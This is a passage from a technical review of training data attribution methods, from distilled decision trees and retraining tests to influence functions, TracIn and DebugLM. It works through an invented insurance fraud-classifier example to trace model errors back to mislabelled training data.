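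Cases outside the leaf can also matter more than cases inside it. Suppose handlers closed a theft claim as genuine whenever the description gave a police report number. The training data has 200 such claims, all labelled genuine, but 125 are actually frauds. The tree can't test the description, so these claims end up in many leaves. The reviewer's leaf has 40 of them, including the 25 frauds she found, and the other 160 are elsewhere. The network uses the descriptions, and it has learned from all 200 claims that a police report number, which the reviewer's claim also has, means a genuine claim.

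A 900-dollar theft on a ten-year-old policy may then have helped cause the error, even though it is far from her leaf in the tree. Her leaf contains 88 correctly labelled thefts without a report number, and changing any one of them might not affect how her claim is classified.

### PALM's test of the remaining data

Krishnan and Wu define influence in causal terms. A subset of the training data influences a prediction if changing the subset's labels or features would make the prediction more likely to change. To test the regions found by PALM, their program that divides the data with a tree, they changed the rest of the data instead:

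1. Pick a test case that the network misclassifies.
2. Select a subset of the training data to explain the error.
3. Flip the labels of a random 25% of the training cases outside the subset.
4. Retrain the network and see whether its prediction for the test case changes.

They ran 1,000 trials for ten randomly chosen errors. The prediction changed about 25% of the time with a random subset, at most 5% of the time with the nearest neighbours or the nearest of ten clusters, and at most 1% of the time with PALM's region. The random and nearest-neighbour subsets were as large as PALM's region, so PALM's lower rate than theirs wasn't just the result of excluding more cases from the flips. The clusters, however, could be larger or smaller.

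This is good evidence that the data outside PALM's regions mattered little to these errors while the regions stayed intact, because the damage outside was severe. For a region of average size in the film data, with 16 sub-models, it would amount to about 95,000 wrong labels. But ten errors are a small sample. Even if none of them depended on outside data, as many as 28% of all errors could.

The test can't show which cases inside a region matter, because Krishnan and Wu left all of them unchanged. A region with one decisive case and thousands of irrelevant ones would pass as easily as a region where every case contributed. The result for random subsets is consistent with a single decisive case, though other explanations fit too. If a prediction depended on only one training label, it would change whenever that label was flipped, which would happen in 25% of trials unless the case was in the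 subset left unchanged.

Random flips are also a weak test of the outside data when the real problem is systematic. If a share p of the labels in some group are fraudulent, flipping a random 25% of them gives, on average, a share of

0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

When p is below one half, the new share is too, so the flips rarely reverse a clear majority in a large group. Of the 160 outside claims with a police report number, about 120 would still be labeled genuine after the flips. The network could learn the same pattern from them, and the insurer would then conclude that the 160 claims hardly matter. Correcting the labels of the 100 frauds among them changes 62.5% of the labels, all in the same direction, and could well change the prediction.

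To find out whether the leaf's own cases matter, the insurer has to change those cases, as Krishnan and Wu's definition implies.

### Letting the tree make the decision

The gap between the leaf and the decision disappears if the tree makes the decision itself. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) run each text through a trained language model and take the values from the layer just before its output. They then fit a simple model (a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier or a set of clusters) to these values and the recorded labels, and use its answer in place of the network's. Their tree gives an input the majority label of the training cases in the leaf it reaches, so the label comes directly from those cases.

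The tree's accuracy was within one percentage point of the network's in all six combinations of model and task that Su and colleagues tested. They used three language models and two tasks, which were recognising toxic statements in the ToxiGen dataset and deciding whether one sentence follows from another in the e-SNLI dataset. With DeBERTa, the most accurate of the three models on both tasks, the tree got 82.55% of the ToxiGen cases right and the network 82.77%. On e-SNLI, the tree got 91.93% and the network 91.75%.

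But the tree misses more of the rarer class than DeBERTa does, which overall accuracy doesn't show. Only about a quarter of the ToxiGen statements are toxic. DeBERTa found 73.9% of the toxic statements in the test set, and the tree found 62.1%. If an insurer let such a tree decide, it might miss many more frauds at almost the same overall accuracy.

Su and colleagues then looked for training cases whose removal would change a decision, using only DeBERTa's representation. For the tree, the candidates were the cases in the input's own leaf with the predicted label. The program removed them in batches, starting with those closest to the input, and refitted the tree after each batch. Once the decision changed, the program looked for a smaller set whose removal would still change it. For nearest neighbours, the candidates were all training cases with the predicted label.

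| Model making the decision | Decisions changed, ToxiGen | Median cases removed, ToxiGen | Decisions changed, e-SNLI | Median cases removed, e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 12.02% | 24 | 3.23% | 89 |
| Nearest neighbours | 100% | 211 | 100% | 77.5 |
| Clusters | 100% | 6,377 | 100% | 140,523 |

The medians cover only the successful sets, so the tree's medians come from the few decisions that were easiest to change. Su and colleagues attribute both the tree's low success rate and its small sets to its small pool of candidates, which all come from one leaf. On e-SNLI, however, the nearest-neighbour sets were slightly smaller than the tree's.

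Refitting probably contributed too. If the tree's tests had stayed fixed, removing enough cases with the predicted label would always have changed the vote, unless the leaf contained no other label. But refitting can change the regions. Every leaf had to contain at least 20 cases. Suppose a leaf held 900 harmless statements and 12 toxic ones. Without the 900, the 12 are too few to form a leaf, so they fall into a neighbouring region, where harmless statements may again be the majority.

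So even when the vote is based entirely on the leaf's cases, removing them usually doesn't change the decision. This result is about the tree, not the network. Su and colleagues trained the network on all the cases and didn't retrain it after the removals, so the removed cases still affected the values the tree used. They also didn't try to make the tree imitate the network. Retraining the network without those cases might change its decisions more or less often than removing them changed the tree's.

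### How much retraining changes by itself

To learn about its network, the insurer has to retrain it. But a second run on the same data will produce a somewhat different network, because training starts from random parameter values and takes the cases in a random order. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) therefore treats a dataset as producing a distribution of possible networks, and defines a case's influence as how that distribution changes when the case is left out.

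Random variation between training runs can hide the effect of a single case. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) removed one training image at a time, retrained a small image classifier and measured how its loss on each test image changed. They did this with ten random starts and tested whether each effect differed from zero. With 500 training images of animals and vehicles, the p-value averaged 0.69 over all pairs of training and test images. With 150 images of handwritten digits, it averaged 0.33. Pairs with a consistent effect were rare, and Nguyen, Seo and Oh recommend trusting estimates of influence only for those pairs.

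Much of the variation came from the starting values. When every run began from the same values and only the order of the images differed, the average p-value fell to 0.025 on the digits but only to 0.49 on the other images.

Groups of cases should have larger effects than single cases, but random variation can be large even compared with those effects. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) trained networks on many random halves of a dataset, repeating the training on each half with different random seeds. For an image classifier, the variance between seeds was 3.43 times the variance between halves, so the seed mattered more than which half of the data was used. For two language models, the ratios were 0.19 and 0.39. Those models started from already trained parameters, which may explain why the seed mattered less.

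Averaging over R runs divides the seed variance by R. Using five runs per training set is common, and would reduce the image classifier's ratio to about 0.69. An insurer that trains its network from scratch will probably need more than one or two runs.

### A test for the insurer's leaf

The insurer can test the leaf by changing its cases and comparing the effect with that of the same change made elsewhere:

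1. Decide which cases to change, how to change them and which prediction to watch, before any retraining.
2. Retrain the network on the unchanged data with several random seeds.
3. Change the cases in the leaf and retrain with the same seeds.
4. Make the same change to random sets of the same size and class mix from outside the leaf, with a new random set for each run.
5. Make the same change to an equally large set of the error's nearest neighbours, again with the same class mix.
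6. Compare how often each group of networks classifies the claim correctly, and how far their scores differ.

Using the same seeds in every group removes some random variation, because any effect a seed has on all the training sets alike cancels in the comparison. Relabelling cases has an advantage over removing them here, because it keeps the number of cases the same, so a seed can also put them in the same order in every group.

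The class mix matters because extra fraud labels anywhere in the data can make the network slightly more likely to call any claim fraudulent. The reviewer wants to change 25 labels from genuine to fraudulent, so each comparison set must also consist of 25 claims labelled genuine. If she wanted to remove the whole leaf instead, each comparison set would need 123 claims labelled genuine and five labelled fraudulent, as in the leaf. A random set of 128 claims would contain about 13 labelled fraudulent.

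Suppose the insurer retrains the network 40 times for each row of the table below. The last column gives the average log-odds of fraud. The network classifies the claim as fraudulent when the log-odds are above zero. The results are invented.

| Labels changed to fraudulent | Runs that classify the claim as fraudulent, of 40 | Average log-odds of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −3.2 |
| 25 random claims | 3 | −2.8 |
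| The 25 frauds in the leaf | 14 | −0.7 |
| The 25 nearest neighbours | 24 | 0.5 |
| All 125 frauds with a police report number | 37 | 2.7 |

Retraining alone corrects the error in two runs out of 40, so if the insurer had corrected the leaf's labels and retrained only once, a right answer could have been luck. If retraining alone had given the right answer in 20 runs, the error would have been largely due to chance, and the insurer might do better to average several networks' answers than to search for bad data.

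Correcting the leaf's labels gives the right answer in 35% of runs, compared with 7.5% for random sets. The difference is 27.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 11 to 44, so the 25 wrong labels did contribute to the error. But the network still gets the claim wrong in most runs, while correcting all 125 frauds nearly always fixes it, so the 100 wrong labels outside the leaf mattered too. The reviewer could have found those by searching all the descriptions for police report numbers once she had noticed the pattern in her leaf.

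The nearest neighbours have a larger effect than the leaf's frauds, so the leaf was not the best way to find the most influential claims. But if the insurer relabelled the neighbours to fix this one prediction, it would add wrong labels to the training data, because some of those claims are genuine.

The log-odds column makes better use of the runs than the count of correct answers. Suppose the log-odds vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.9. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference D between two groups at the usual 5% level, the insurer needs about

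2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.9² / D²

runs per group. The leaf and the random sets differ by 2.1, which gives 13 runs per group. With only the counts, the same comparison takes about 31. Matching the seeds should reduce both numbers.

The insurer should look at the spread of the results as well as the average. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) compares two suspect training cases. Removing one always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing the other raises it by a full point in a tenth of runs, so the average gain is the same. Someone who will retrain only once should remove the case with the reliable effect, but someone who will train many networks and keep the best might prefer to remove the other.

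The result also depends on whether the traced cases are removed or have their labels corrected. If the insurer had removed the 128 claims instead of correcting their labels, it might have seen almost no effect, because the network would still have learned from the 160 claims elsewhere that a police report number means a genuine claim. A weak effect from removal therefore doesn't prove that the removed cases played no part in the error, since other cases may have been enough to produce it.

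The insurer can also test the leaf against a group of errors. *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* (2021) uses a similar test for bias. It describes training subsets with simple rules, as a path describes a leaf, and defines a subset's causal responsibility as the relative fall in a classifier's bias after the subset is removed and the classifier retrained. The insurer can measure the relative fall in errors instead. If networks trained on the original labels misclassify an average of 11 of the 50 new theft claims, and those trained on the corrected labels an average of five, the wrong labels account for 6/11, or 55%, of the errors. The 50 predictions from each run come from one network and share its random variation, so the insurer should base the uncertainty on the number of runs, not the number of predictions.

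### When correcting the data changes little

Suppose the network had still classified the claim as genuine in 36 of 40 runs after the insurer corrected all 125 labels. The corrections would be worth keeping for other reasons, but the main cause of this error would probably be something else, perhaps a missing feature or the way the engineers trained the network. The engineers can test the training method the same way, by keeping the data fixed and changing the settings.

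Data and training method can also cause an error together. Yona, Ghorbani and Zou (2021), in *Who's responsible?*, give an example in which one group of training cases has the wrong labels. A classifier limited to one straight boundary does not fit those labels and gets every test case right, while a more flexible classifier fits them and gets only 80% right. Either correcting the labels or switching to the simpler classifier would fix the problem, so it makes little sense to attribute the error to the data or the training method alone.

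Yona and colleagues use a score called Extended Shapley to divide the blame between the learning algorithm and the training data. To score an algorithm, they train it and a baseline on random subsets of the data, with every subset size equally likely, and average the difference in performance. They tested a classifier that recognised gender in photographs and was 22.9 percentage points more accurate for white men than for black women. Using the score, they attributed 22.1 of those points to the algorithm and 0.8 to the training data.

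Better data might still have reduced the gap. The baseline was a hypothetical classifier with no gap, whatever its training data, so the algorithm's 22.1 points are its average gap over the random subsets. The gap was therefore about as large with fewer photographs. But all the subsets came from the same 1,000 photographs, 5% of which were of black people, so the score doesn't measure what would happen with a more balanced collection. An insurer can find out whether corrected labels would help only by training on them.

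### When retraining costs too much

The full comparison above takes 200 training runs. If the insurer's network trains in 20 minutes, that is about 67 hours of computer time. Comparing only the leaf with random sets, at 13 runs each, takes less than nine hours. For a large language model, even a few full runs may be infeasible. Su and colleagues considered repeated retraining infeasible for their model.

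If the insurer can do only a few runs, it should use them on the leaf and the random sets, and measure log-odds. It can pool all the runs to estimate the random variation instead of estimating it separately for each group. Vary and colleagues use a related method to score programs that predict the effects of training data. They train on each subset only twice, estimate the seed variance from the differences between the paired runs, and correct the score for it. This matched the accuracy of the usual five runs per subset with two to five times fewer runs in total. The method works because they average over many subsets, so it would not make the result for a single claim as precise.

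A faster test retrains only the network's last layer. For two classes, this layer is usually a logistic regression on the values from the layer before it, and fitting one takes seconds. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) gives an efficient way to search, in two-class models such as logistic regression, for the smallest set of training labels that would flip a prediction if changed. But the earlier layers of the insurer's network also learned from the wrong labels. They may already represent claims with a police report number much like other genuine claims, and refitting the last layer might not undo that. A changed prediction therefore shows that the labels matter to the last layer, but an unchanged one doesn't rule out an effect through the earlier layers.

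Training cases can be removed from some classifiers without retraining from scratch. *Example-based Explanations for Random Forests using Machine Unlearning* (2024) uses this to estimate how much a subset of the training data, defined by a rule, contributes to a random forest's bias. An insurer whose teacher is a random forest could try the same method on the training cases in a leaf of the distilled tree, but the method doesn't apply to neural networks.

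For neural networks, Panda and colleagues estimate influence from a single training run, whereas a straightforward version of their test would need hundreds of runs with the suspect cases and hundreds without. At each training step, they calculate how strongly the update from a batch of cases would change the loss on the test case, once for a batch that includes the suspect cases and once for a batch that doesn't. The easier it is to tell the two sets of values apart, the larger the estimated influence. On handwritten digits, the results depended much less on the order of the training cases than those of three other methods, including influence functions, which estimate the effect of a removal mathematically. Panda and colleagues also used their method to find planted training examples that steered the opinions expressed by a language model with eight billion parameters. The method still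 extrapolates from single steps to a whole run, so a high score for the leaf's claims would be further evidence that they caused the error but wouldn't replace the retraining test.

If none of this is possible, the reviewer should report the 25 wrong labels as a fault in the data and only a possible cause of the error. The insurer can still correct them without knowing their effect. When it next needs to retrain the network, it can train one version with the corrections and one without, using the same seed, and compare them on all the theft claims that investigators have settled since.

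## When another method finds the training data better

The reviewer used the insurer's tree to find 25 wrong labels, but 100 more with the same cause were in other leaves. Another method might have found more of them. The right method depends on whether she wants to know where the network tends to fail, which past claims it treats like the misjudged one, or which past claims changed its answer.

### Where the network fails

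A distilled tree is trained to predict the network's classes, so its tests separate claims that the network classifies differently. To find where the network fails, the insurer can take new claims that investigators have settled, mark each one "right" or "wrong" according to whether the network classified it correctly, and use the same software to train a tree to predict those marks.

The change can lead to entirely different tests. Suppose investigators have settled 2,000 new claims. The network classifies 200 of them as fraudulent and gets 120 wrong.

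| Test | Classified as fraudulent, if yes | Classified as fraudulent, if no | Gain in the distilled tree | Misclassified, if yes | Misclassified, if no | Gain in the error tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount over 5,000 dollars | 110 of 500 | 90 of 1,500 | 0.0096 | 35 of 500 | 85 of 1,500 | 0.0001 |
| Theft | 40 of 400 | 160 of 1,600 | 0 | 72 of 400 | 48 of 1,600 | 0.0072 |

The distilled tree splits first on the claim amount. A first split on theft would not help it predict the network's output, because the network classifies 10% of both theft claims and other claims as fraudulent. The error tree splits first on theft, because the network is wrong on 18% of theft claims and only 3% of other claims.

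The reviewer can also run the training claims through this tree. About 1,640 of the 8,192 claims are thefts, which is too many to read. But they include all 200 claims with a police report number, while her leaf in the distilled tree had only 40 of them. A random sample of 50 thefts would contain about six with a police report number.

An error tree needs claims that an investigator has checked, while a distilled tree needs only the network's labels, which it can produce for any number of open claims. The checked claims should also be ones the network wasn't trained on, because it gets most of its training claims right. With 120 errors, a tree of 32 leaves would average fewer than four errors per leaf, so the tree has to stay small. The reviewer should read the leaves' error rates and ignore their classes. Most of the network's answers are right even for thefts, so both leaves are classed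 as "right", and a tree that never predicts an error is 94% accurate.

Cito and colleagues published a related method, Machine Learning Model Diagnosis (MMD), in 2021. MMD builds simple conditions from every feature, such as "more than two files removed", and searches for rules that combine these conditions to cover many errors and few correct answers, favoring short rules. At Facebook, its rules showed that long crash traces from iOS were a major source of errors in a model called Bug2Commit. Engineers then added features to the model, and it made fewer errors.

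MMD is slow on large datasets. In *Explaining Mispredictions of Machine Learning Models with Influential Input Features*, Buchwinkler tried three replacements for MMD's search and found that decision trees gave slightly better rules in far less time. In *Efficient Understanding of Machine Learning Model Mispredictions*, Eberlein, Cito and Grunske describe a later version that first trains a random forest to predict the errors and keeps the forest's three most important features. It then grows a tree of depth two on those features, keeps the best rule, sets aside the cases that the rule covers, and repeats until its rules cover 60% of the errors.

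On 11 datasets, this took between half a second and 12 seconds, while MMD took one to 38 minutes, and the rules were significantly better on ten of the datasets. They were still far from exact, as only 20% to 58% of the cases they flagged were errors. These figures need to be compared with the overall error rate. For conflicts between changes to Python code, 34% of flagged cases were errors. Models for that task are right about 95% of the time, so if the overall error rate was 5%, a flagged case was about seven times as likely as average to be an error. One rule for hotel bookings covered 85% of the errors, but it included every lead time from 8 to 228 days, which is too broad a range to suggest a cause. All the classifiers were random forests, and Eberlein and colleagues leave neural networks to future work.

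Text has to be converted into readable features before a tree can use it. In *Accountable Error Characterization*, Misra, Liu and Mahmud (2021) did this for a network that classified the sentiment of airline tweets. They had trained the network on film reviews, and it classified only 60% of 11,664 tweets correctly. They counted features such as emotional words, questions, names and times, and trained a random forest to predict the network's errors from these counts. One highly ranked feature was the mention of a time. For example, the network classified a tweet as neutral although the customer had been on hold for 90 minutes and was plainly unhappy.

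The forest was only slightly better at finding errors than the network's own uncertainty. In a test set where half the answers were wrong, 38 of the forest's top 50 choices were errors, compared with 37 of the 50 tweets on which the network was least certain. The insurer gets that uncertainty without extra work. The forest also suggests a reason for the errors, but it only ranks features, while a single tree would identify a region.

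A tree may also find no pattern that lasts. Shaowang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Causal Physical Error Discovery in Video Analytics Systems*, studied a network that counts people in surveillance video. They described each frame by its colours, brightness and share of edges, and grew trees of depth ten to predict whether the network's count was correct, too low or too high. The figures are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on each of the three classes, so guessing gives 33%.

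| Video | On the frames used to grow the tree | On other frames |
|---|---|---|
| Scene 0000 | 62% | 33% |
| Scene 0001 | 64% | 32% |
| Scene 0102 | 49% | 34% |
| Two scenes for growing, the third for testing | 81% | 34% |

The errors had a pattern. The network missed people behind a street light, for example, and its undercounts rose as a group walked into a dark area. But the trees fitted coincidences among neighbouring frames. A shallower tree might have overfitted less, but Shaowang and colleagues report only trees of depth ten. They propose looking instead for moments when the error rate changes together with a measurement such as brightness. The insurer should test its error tree on errors not used to grow it, and discard the tree if it does no better than chance.

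### Which past claims the network treats alike

A reviewer who starts from one error can look for its nearest neighbours in the training data instead of using the tree's regions. Which neighbours she finds depends on how she measures distance. In *Explainable Debugger for Black-box Machine Learning Models*, Rasouli and Yu compare the features' contributions to two predictions rather than the inputs themselves. A feature's contribution is how far it moves the prediction away from the model's average.

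Suppose the network gives the average claim a 90% probability of being genuine. The contributions below are in percentage points.

| Theft claim | Amount | Age of policy | Type of claim | Probability of genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The error: 7,400 dollars, 4 months | −8 | +11 | +3 | 96% |
| 12,000 dollars, 2 months | −9 | +12 | +3 | 96% |
| 7,300 dollars, 30 months | −8 | −6 | +3 | 79% |

The second claim differs from the error by 4,600 dollars, but its contributions are nearly the same. The third differs by only 100 dollars, but its policy's age counts against it.

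Rasouli and Yu's debugger works as follows:

1. For every training case, compute each feature's contribution to the class that the model predicts.
2. Store the lists of contributions in an index built for finding nearest neighbours.
3. Look up the K training cases whose contributions are closest to those of the error.
4. Choose B of them to explain, where B is the number that the reviewer has time for.

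They estimate the contributions with Shapley sampling values. The program adds a case's features one at a time, in random order, taking the remaining features from other cases, and averages the change in the prediction when each feature is added. With 42 features and 100 samples for each feature, the insurer would have to run its network about 69 million times for the 8,192 claims. That may take a few hours for a small network, but the insurer only has to do it once for each version.

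For step 4, the program looks for a varied set. It notes which few features contribute most to each neighbour, and sets the other contributions to zero. The score of a set R is

score(R) = Σ_j [Σ_{i in R} |c_ij|] × Var_{i in R}(b_ij)

where c_ij is the contribution of feature j to case i, and b_ij is 1 if j is one of that case's top features and 0 otherwise. A feature that is important to every case in the set has a variance of zero and adds nothing.

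Suppose the reviewer has time to check only two of three neighbours, and the program keeps two features for each. The amount and the policy's age matter most for neighbour A (0.30 and 0.20) and neighbour B (0.28 and 0.22), while the amount and fault matter most for neighbour C (0.10 and 0.25). A and B have the largest contributions, but as a pair they score zero because their top features are the same. B and C score 0.22 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.1175, and A and C score 0.1125, so the program picks B and C. With hundreds of neighbours there are too many sets to try them all, so Rasouli and Yu use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best sets found so far.

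The ten neighbours chosen this way had more varied explanations than ten drawn at random, and more of them were cases that the model had also got wrong. That should help a reviewer notice contrasts, but Rasouli and Yu didn't test this with people.

They did test whether the neighbours affected the error. For each combination of dataset and model, they ran 100 trials with ten randomly chosen misclassified cases. For each case, they reversed the labels of all K neighbours, retrained the model with the same random seed and checked whether its prediction changed. They repeated the test with neighbours chosen for similar feature values and with neighbours chosen for similar predicted probabilities. These are the shares of predictions that changed for the neural network.

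| Dataset | Neighbours relabelled | Similar contributions | Similar feature values | Similar probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | 2,000 | 83% | 69% | 35% |
| German credit | 200 | 87% | 77% | 19% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 500 | 90% | 82% | 22% |

Contributions also ranked first for the other two kinds of model, though they changed only 33% of predictions for logistic regression on the income data.

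The neighbourhoods were very large. In the German credit data, 200 cases are a quarter of the training set, and reversing that many labels is a drastic change. The comparison between methods is more informative, because all three relabelled the same number of cases, but it didn't control for class. Cases with similar contributions mostly have the same predicted class, so reversing their labels pushes the model in one direction, whereas neighbours by feature value include both classes, so their reversals partly cancel out. Class can't be the whole explanation, since cases with similar probabilities also share a class but had the least effect. The errors also came from the training data, where a case may be among its own neighbours, so the results may not carry over to new claims like the reviewer's.

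The method is designed for tables, but the insurer could treat the whole description as a single feature and swap it for the description of another claim. A description with a police report number would then make a large contribution towards "genuine". Claims with that contribution would move closer together even if the distilled tree had put them in different leaves, although differences in the other contributions would keep some of them apart.

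A local surrogate needs much less computing. It is a simple model that imitates the classifier only in the neighbourhood of one input. Adhikari, Tax and colleagues (2018), in *LEAFAGE*, use one to find similar training cases. Their program starts from the nearest training case that the classifier puts in the opposite class, which should be close to the boundary between the classes. It gathers the training cases around that point, ten per feature from each class, and fits a linear classifier to them. The distance between the error z and a training case t is then

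|w·t − w·z| × ‖t − z‖

where w is the linear classifier's list of weights. The first factor measures how far apart the cases are in the direction that changes the class. The second is the ordinary distance, which Adhikari and colleagues include because the linear classifier is valid only nearby.

Suppose that, after rescaling, the policy's age has a weight of 1 and the amount a weight of 0.2. A claim that differs from the misclassified one by 0.8 in policy age alone has a distance of 1 × 0.8² = 0.64. A claim that differs by 1.0 in the amount alone has a distance of 0.2 × 1.0² = 0.20, so it ranks as more similar even though its unweighted distance is larger. The reviewer receives the most similar cases from both classes, which makes her less likely to see only claims that seem to confirm the network's answer.

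Adhikari and colleagues compared the linear models from their method, LEAFAGE, with those from LIME, a widely used surrogate method that generates artificial inputs. LIME's models matched the classifier more closely in 11 of 18 tests on linear classifiers, and LEAFAGE's did so in 5 of 18 tests on non-linear ones. None of the classifiers was a neural network.

They also asked 86 people to judge explanations of a program that rated houses as high or low in value. People who saw similar houses said they understood the program better than those who saw no explanation. But they weren't significantly better at predicting its answer for another house, scoring 8.83 on average against 8.40 with no explanation. People who saw only a chart of feature weights averaged 7.20, significantly worse than those who saw no explanation. A list of similar claims may therefore make a reviewer feel that she understands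 the network without making her any better at predicting its answers.

### Which past claims changed the answer

Retraining shows the effect of one chosen group of claims, but it doesn't help her choose the group. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate the effect of every training case without retraining. Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, give the score as

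influence = ∇ℓ(x′, y′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x, y)

Here ℓ is the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. The gradient ∇ℓ(x′, y′) measures how the loss on a training case x′ with label y′ changes when each parameter changes slightly, and ∇ℓ(x, y) does the same for the input under investigation and a possible answer y. The Hessian H describes how the average training loss curves around the trained parameters.

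The formula follows from giving a training case a little extra weight ε. The parameters move by about −ε × H⁻¹∇ℓ(x′, y′), and the loss for answer y falls by about ε times the influence. Removing one of n cases is equivalent to setting ε = −1/n, so it raises that loss by about influence/n. If y is the network's wrong answer, the cases with the highest influence contributed most to it. For a relabelled case, the program uses the gradient with the old label minus the gradient with the new one.

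Suppose a network has a single parameter, the gradients are −0.5 for a training claim and −0.8 for the reviewer's claim with the answer "genuine", and H is 0.2. The influence is then 0.5 × 0.8/0.2 = 2, and removing the training claim would raise the loss for "genuine" by 2/8,192, or about 0.0002. The network gives this answer a probability of 96%, for a loss of −ln 0.96 = 0.04, and its classification changes only when the loss reaches 0.69. Removing one claim can't raise the loss that far, so the reviewer has to add up scores over groups of claims. But the formula assumes a small change, so it becomes less reliable as the group grows.

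Memory and computing time are further obstacles. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so a network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which takes up four terabytes at four bytes each. Programs avoid building the full matrix by approximating the product of H⁻¹ and a gradient, but they still have to compute a gradient for every training case. The approximation can also be unstable, and the formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which often isn't true of a neural network.

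A simpler method, TracIn, leaves H out. It uses copies of the network saved at several points during training and computes

Σ_t η_t × ∇ℓ(x′, y′; θ_t)ᵀ ∇ℓ(x, y; θ_t)

where θ_t are the parameters in copy t and η_t is the size of the training steps at that point. Each term belongs to one point in training, so a developer can also see at what stage a case pushed the model towards the error. The insurer can only use TracIn if it saved those copies.

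Ladhak and colleagues tested tracing methods on a language model that summarises news articles. They planted about 6,200 errors in the training summaries, for example by replacing "England" with "China". BM25, an ordinary keyword search, was better at finding the planted errors than both TracIn and a method that compares the model's internal representations.

Their own method trains one copy of the model for a few steps towards its wrong answers and another towards corrected versions of them. It flags the training examples whose loss is higher in the corrected copy, then trains a classifier to recognise them. On the planted errors, the method achieved a mean average precision of 0.93, where 1 means that every planted error ranks above every clean example. On a set of New York Times articles, removing the flagged examples and retraining cut the number of invented names by 70%, compared with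 20% for the best alternative.

The insurer could adapt this with little computation. It would train one network a few steps towards "fraudulent" on the misjudged claim and another a few steps towards "genuine", then run each once over the training claims. Ladhak and colleagues see little benefit from the contrast when there are only two classes, because making one answer more likely makes the other less likely. But they found that measuring losses directly worked better than multiplying gradients.

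Some work from 2025 and 2026 aimed to make influence estimates more trustworthy. Distributional attribution and the test by Panda and colleagues account for random variation between training runs, and Vary and colleagues reduced the number of runs needed to check an estimate. Even with these advances, the influence score for one claim is not a substitute for retraining.

### Building the source into the model

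Other recent methods train a model to output information about its training data. *Provenance Networks* (Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis, 2025) adds a second output to an image classifier. The first output gives the class, and the second gives the position of a matching image in the training set. In the main version, the second output picks only among images of that class.

The second output correctly identified 98% of the training images of handwritten digits, but only 46% of the training photographs of dog breeds. A new image has no correct position, so Kayyam and colleagues checked whether the retrieved image had the right class. When they trained on 90% of the digits, the retrieved image had the right class for 83% of test images, while the class output was right for 99%. They also tried the method on clothing, small colour photographs and faces.

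The second output learns to recognise images, so the image it retrieves doesn't show what affected the classification. The class output doesn't depend on the retrieved image, unlike in the wrapper boxes of Su and colleagues, where the retrieved cases determine the answer. The network also needs more parameters as the training set grows. In one version for 60,000 digits, the last layer alone has 123 million. Kayyam and colleagues report that the position also becomes harder to predict with a larger training set.

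*DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses whole datasets as the sources. This is closer to how developers of large language models work, since they usually remove or reweight a dataset rather than a single example. The method trains the model on two versions of every example, one unchanged and one with a special marker before the question and the name of the dataset after the answer. When a developer later puts the marker before a question, the model adds a dataset name to its answer.

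The researchers tested DebugLM on two eight-billion-parameter models and five datasets, including medical conversations and questions about common misconceptions. With both models, it named the right dataset for about 96% of held-out questions. A separate classifier with one billion parameters did better, at 98% and 99%, and a simple measure of shared word sequences reached 94%. But when the researchers turned two of the datasets into multiple-choice questions, DebugLM stayed accurate while methods that compare texts did much worse.

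DebugLM is also meant to show which stage of training a behaviour came from. The model first learned from example answers in four of the datasets, then from rewards on the fifth, through reinforcement learning. It named the fifth dataset correctly every time, but so did two methods that only compare text, probably because the questions were multiple-choice and easy to recognise. The result is weak evidence that DebugLM can distinguish stages in general.

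A correct name means a question came from the named dataset. It doesn't show that the model would have answered differently without that dataset. To test that, a developer would have to remove the dataset and retrain the model. Mo and colleagues also trained their models to refuse questions resembling a chosen dataset. This worked almost perfectly, and it gives a developer a quick way to contain a problem before finding its cause.

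Neither method can explain an error that an existing network has made. The insurer would have to train a new network with the extra output, and the new network might not make the same error.

### Where a shallow tree has nothing to split on

A shallow tree needs columns that a person can read and whose values separate the cases. A photograph has only pixels, and a threshold on one pixel loses its meaning when the object moves. Text has no columns until someone creates them. A language model's answer is also text, so there may be no fixed set of classes to put on the leaves. If two claims match in every column and differ only in their descriptions, no tree over those columns, however deep, can separate them.

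Someone can add columns, but the tree can use only the details that person thought to include. PALM also needs readable columns. If the data has none, the reviewer should use a method based on the model's gradients or internal values, or start with a keyword search.

In the table below, "causal" means that the method measures what would happen if the training data changed.

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | What the reviewer receives | Causal? | Suitable for |
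|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled tree | The model's answers and the training cases | Reading the files in a leaf | A rule and the cases that fit it | No | Tables; text and images only through readable columns |
| PALM | The same | Training a model for each region | A rule and a larger group of cases | No | Tables; text and images that come with readable columns |
| Tree fitted to errors | The model's answers and correct labels for new inputs | Settling enough new cases | A rule and its error rate | No | Tables; other data, including language models' answers, only through readable columns |
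| Rasouli and Yu's debugger | The model's scores on altered inputs | Many model runs for each training case | A varied set of neighbours that fits her time | No, though relabelling whole neighbourhoods often changed the prediction | Tables |
| LEAFAGE | The model's classes for the training cases | One small linear model for each error | Similar cases from both classes | No | Tables of numbers |
| Influence functions | Parameters, gradients and training cases | A gradient for each case and an approximation of H⁻¹ | A score for each case | An estimate | Any data, if the model is small |
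| TracIn | The same, with copies saved during training | A gradient for each case in each copy | A score for each case, divisible by stage | An estimate | Any data; unreliable in the summarisation test |
| Contrastive attribution | Parameters, training cases and corrected answers | A few training steps and two passes over the data | A score for each case | An estimate | Language models |
| Provenance Networks | Control over training | An output for each training case, or for each case in a class | A similar training image | No | Small image datasets |
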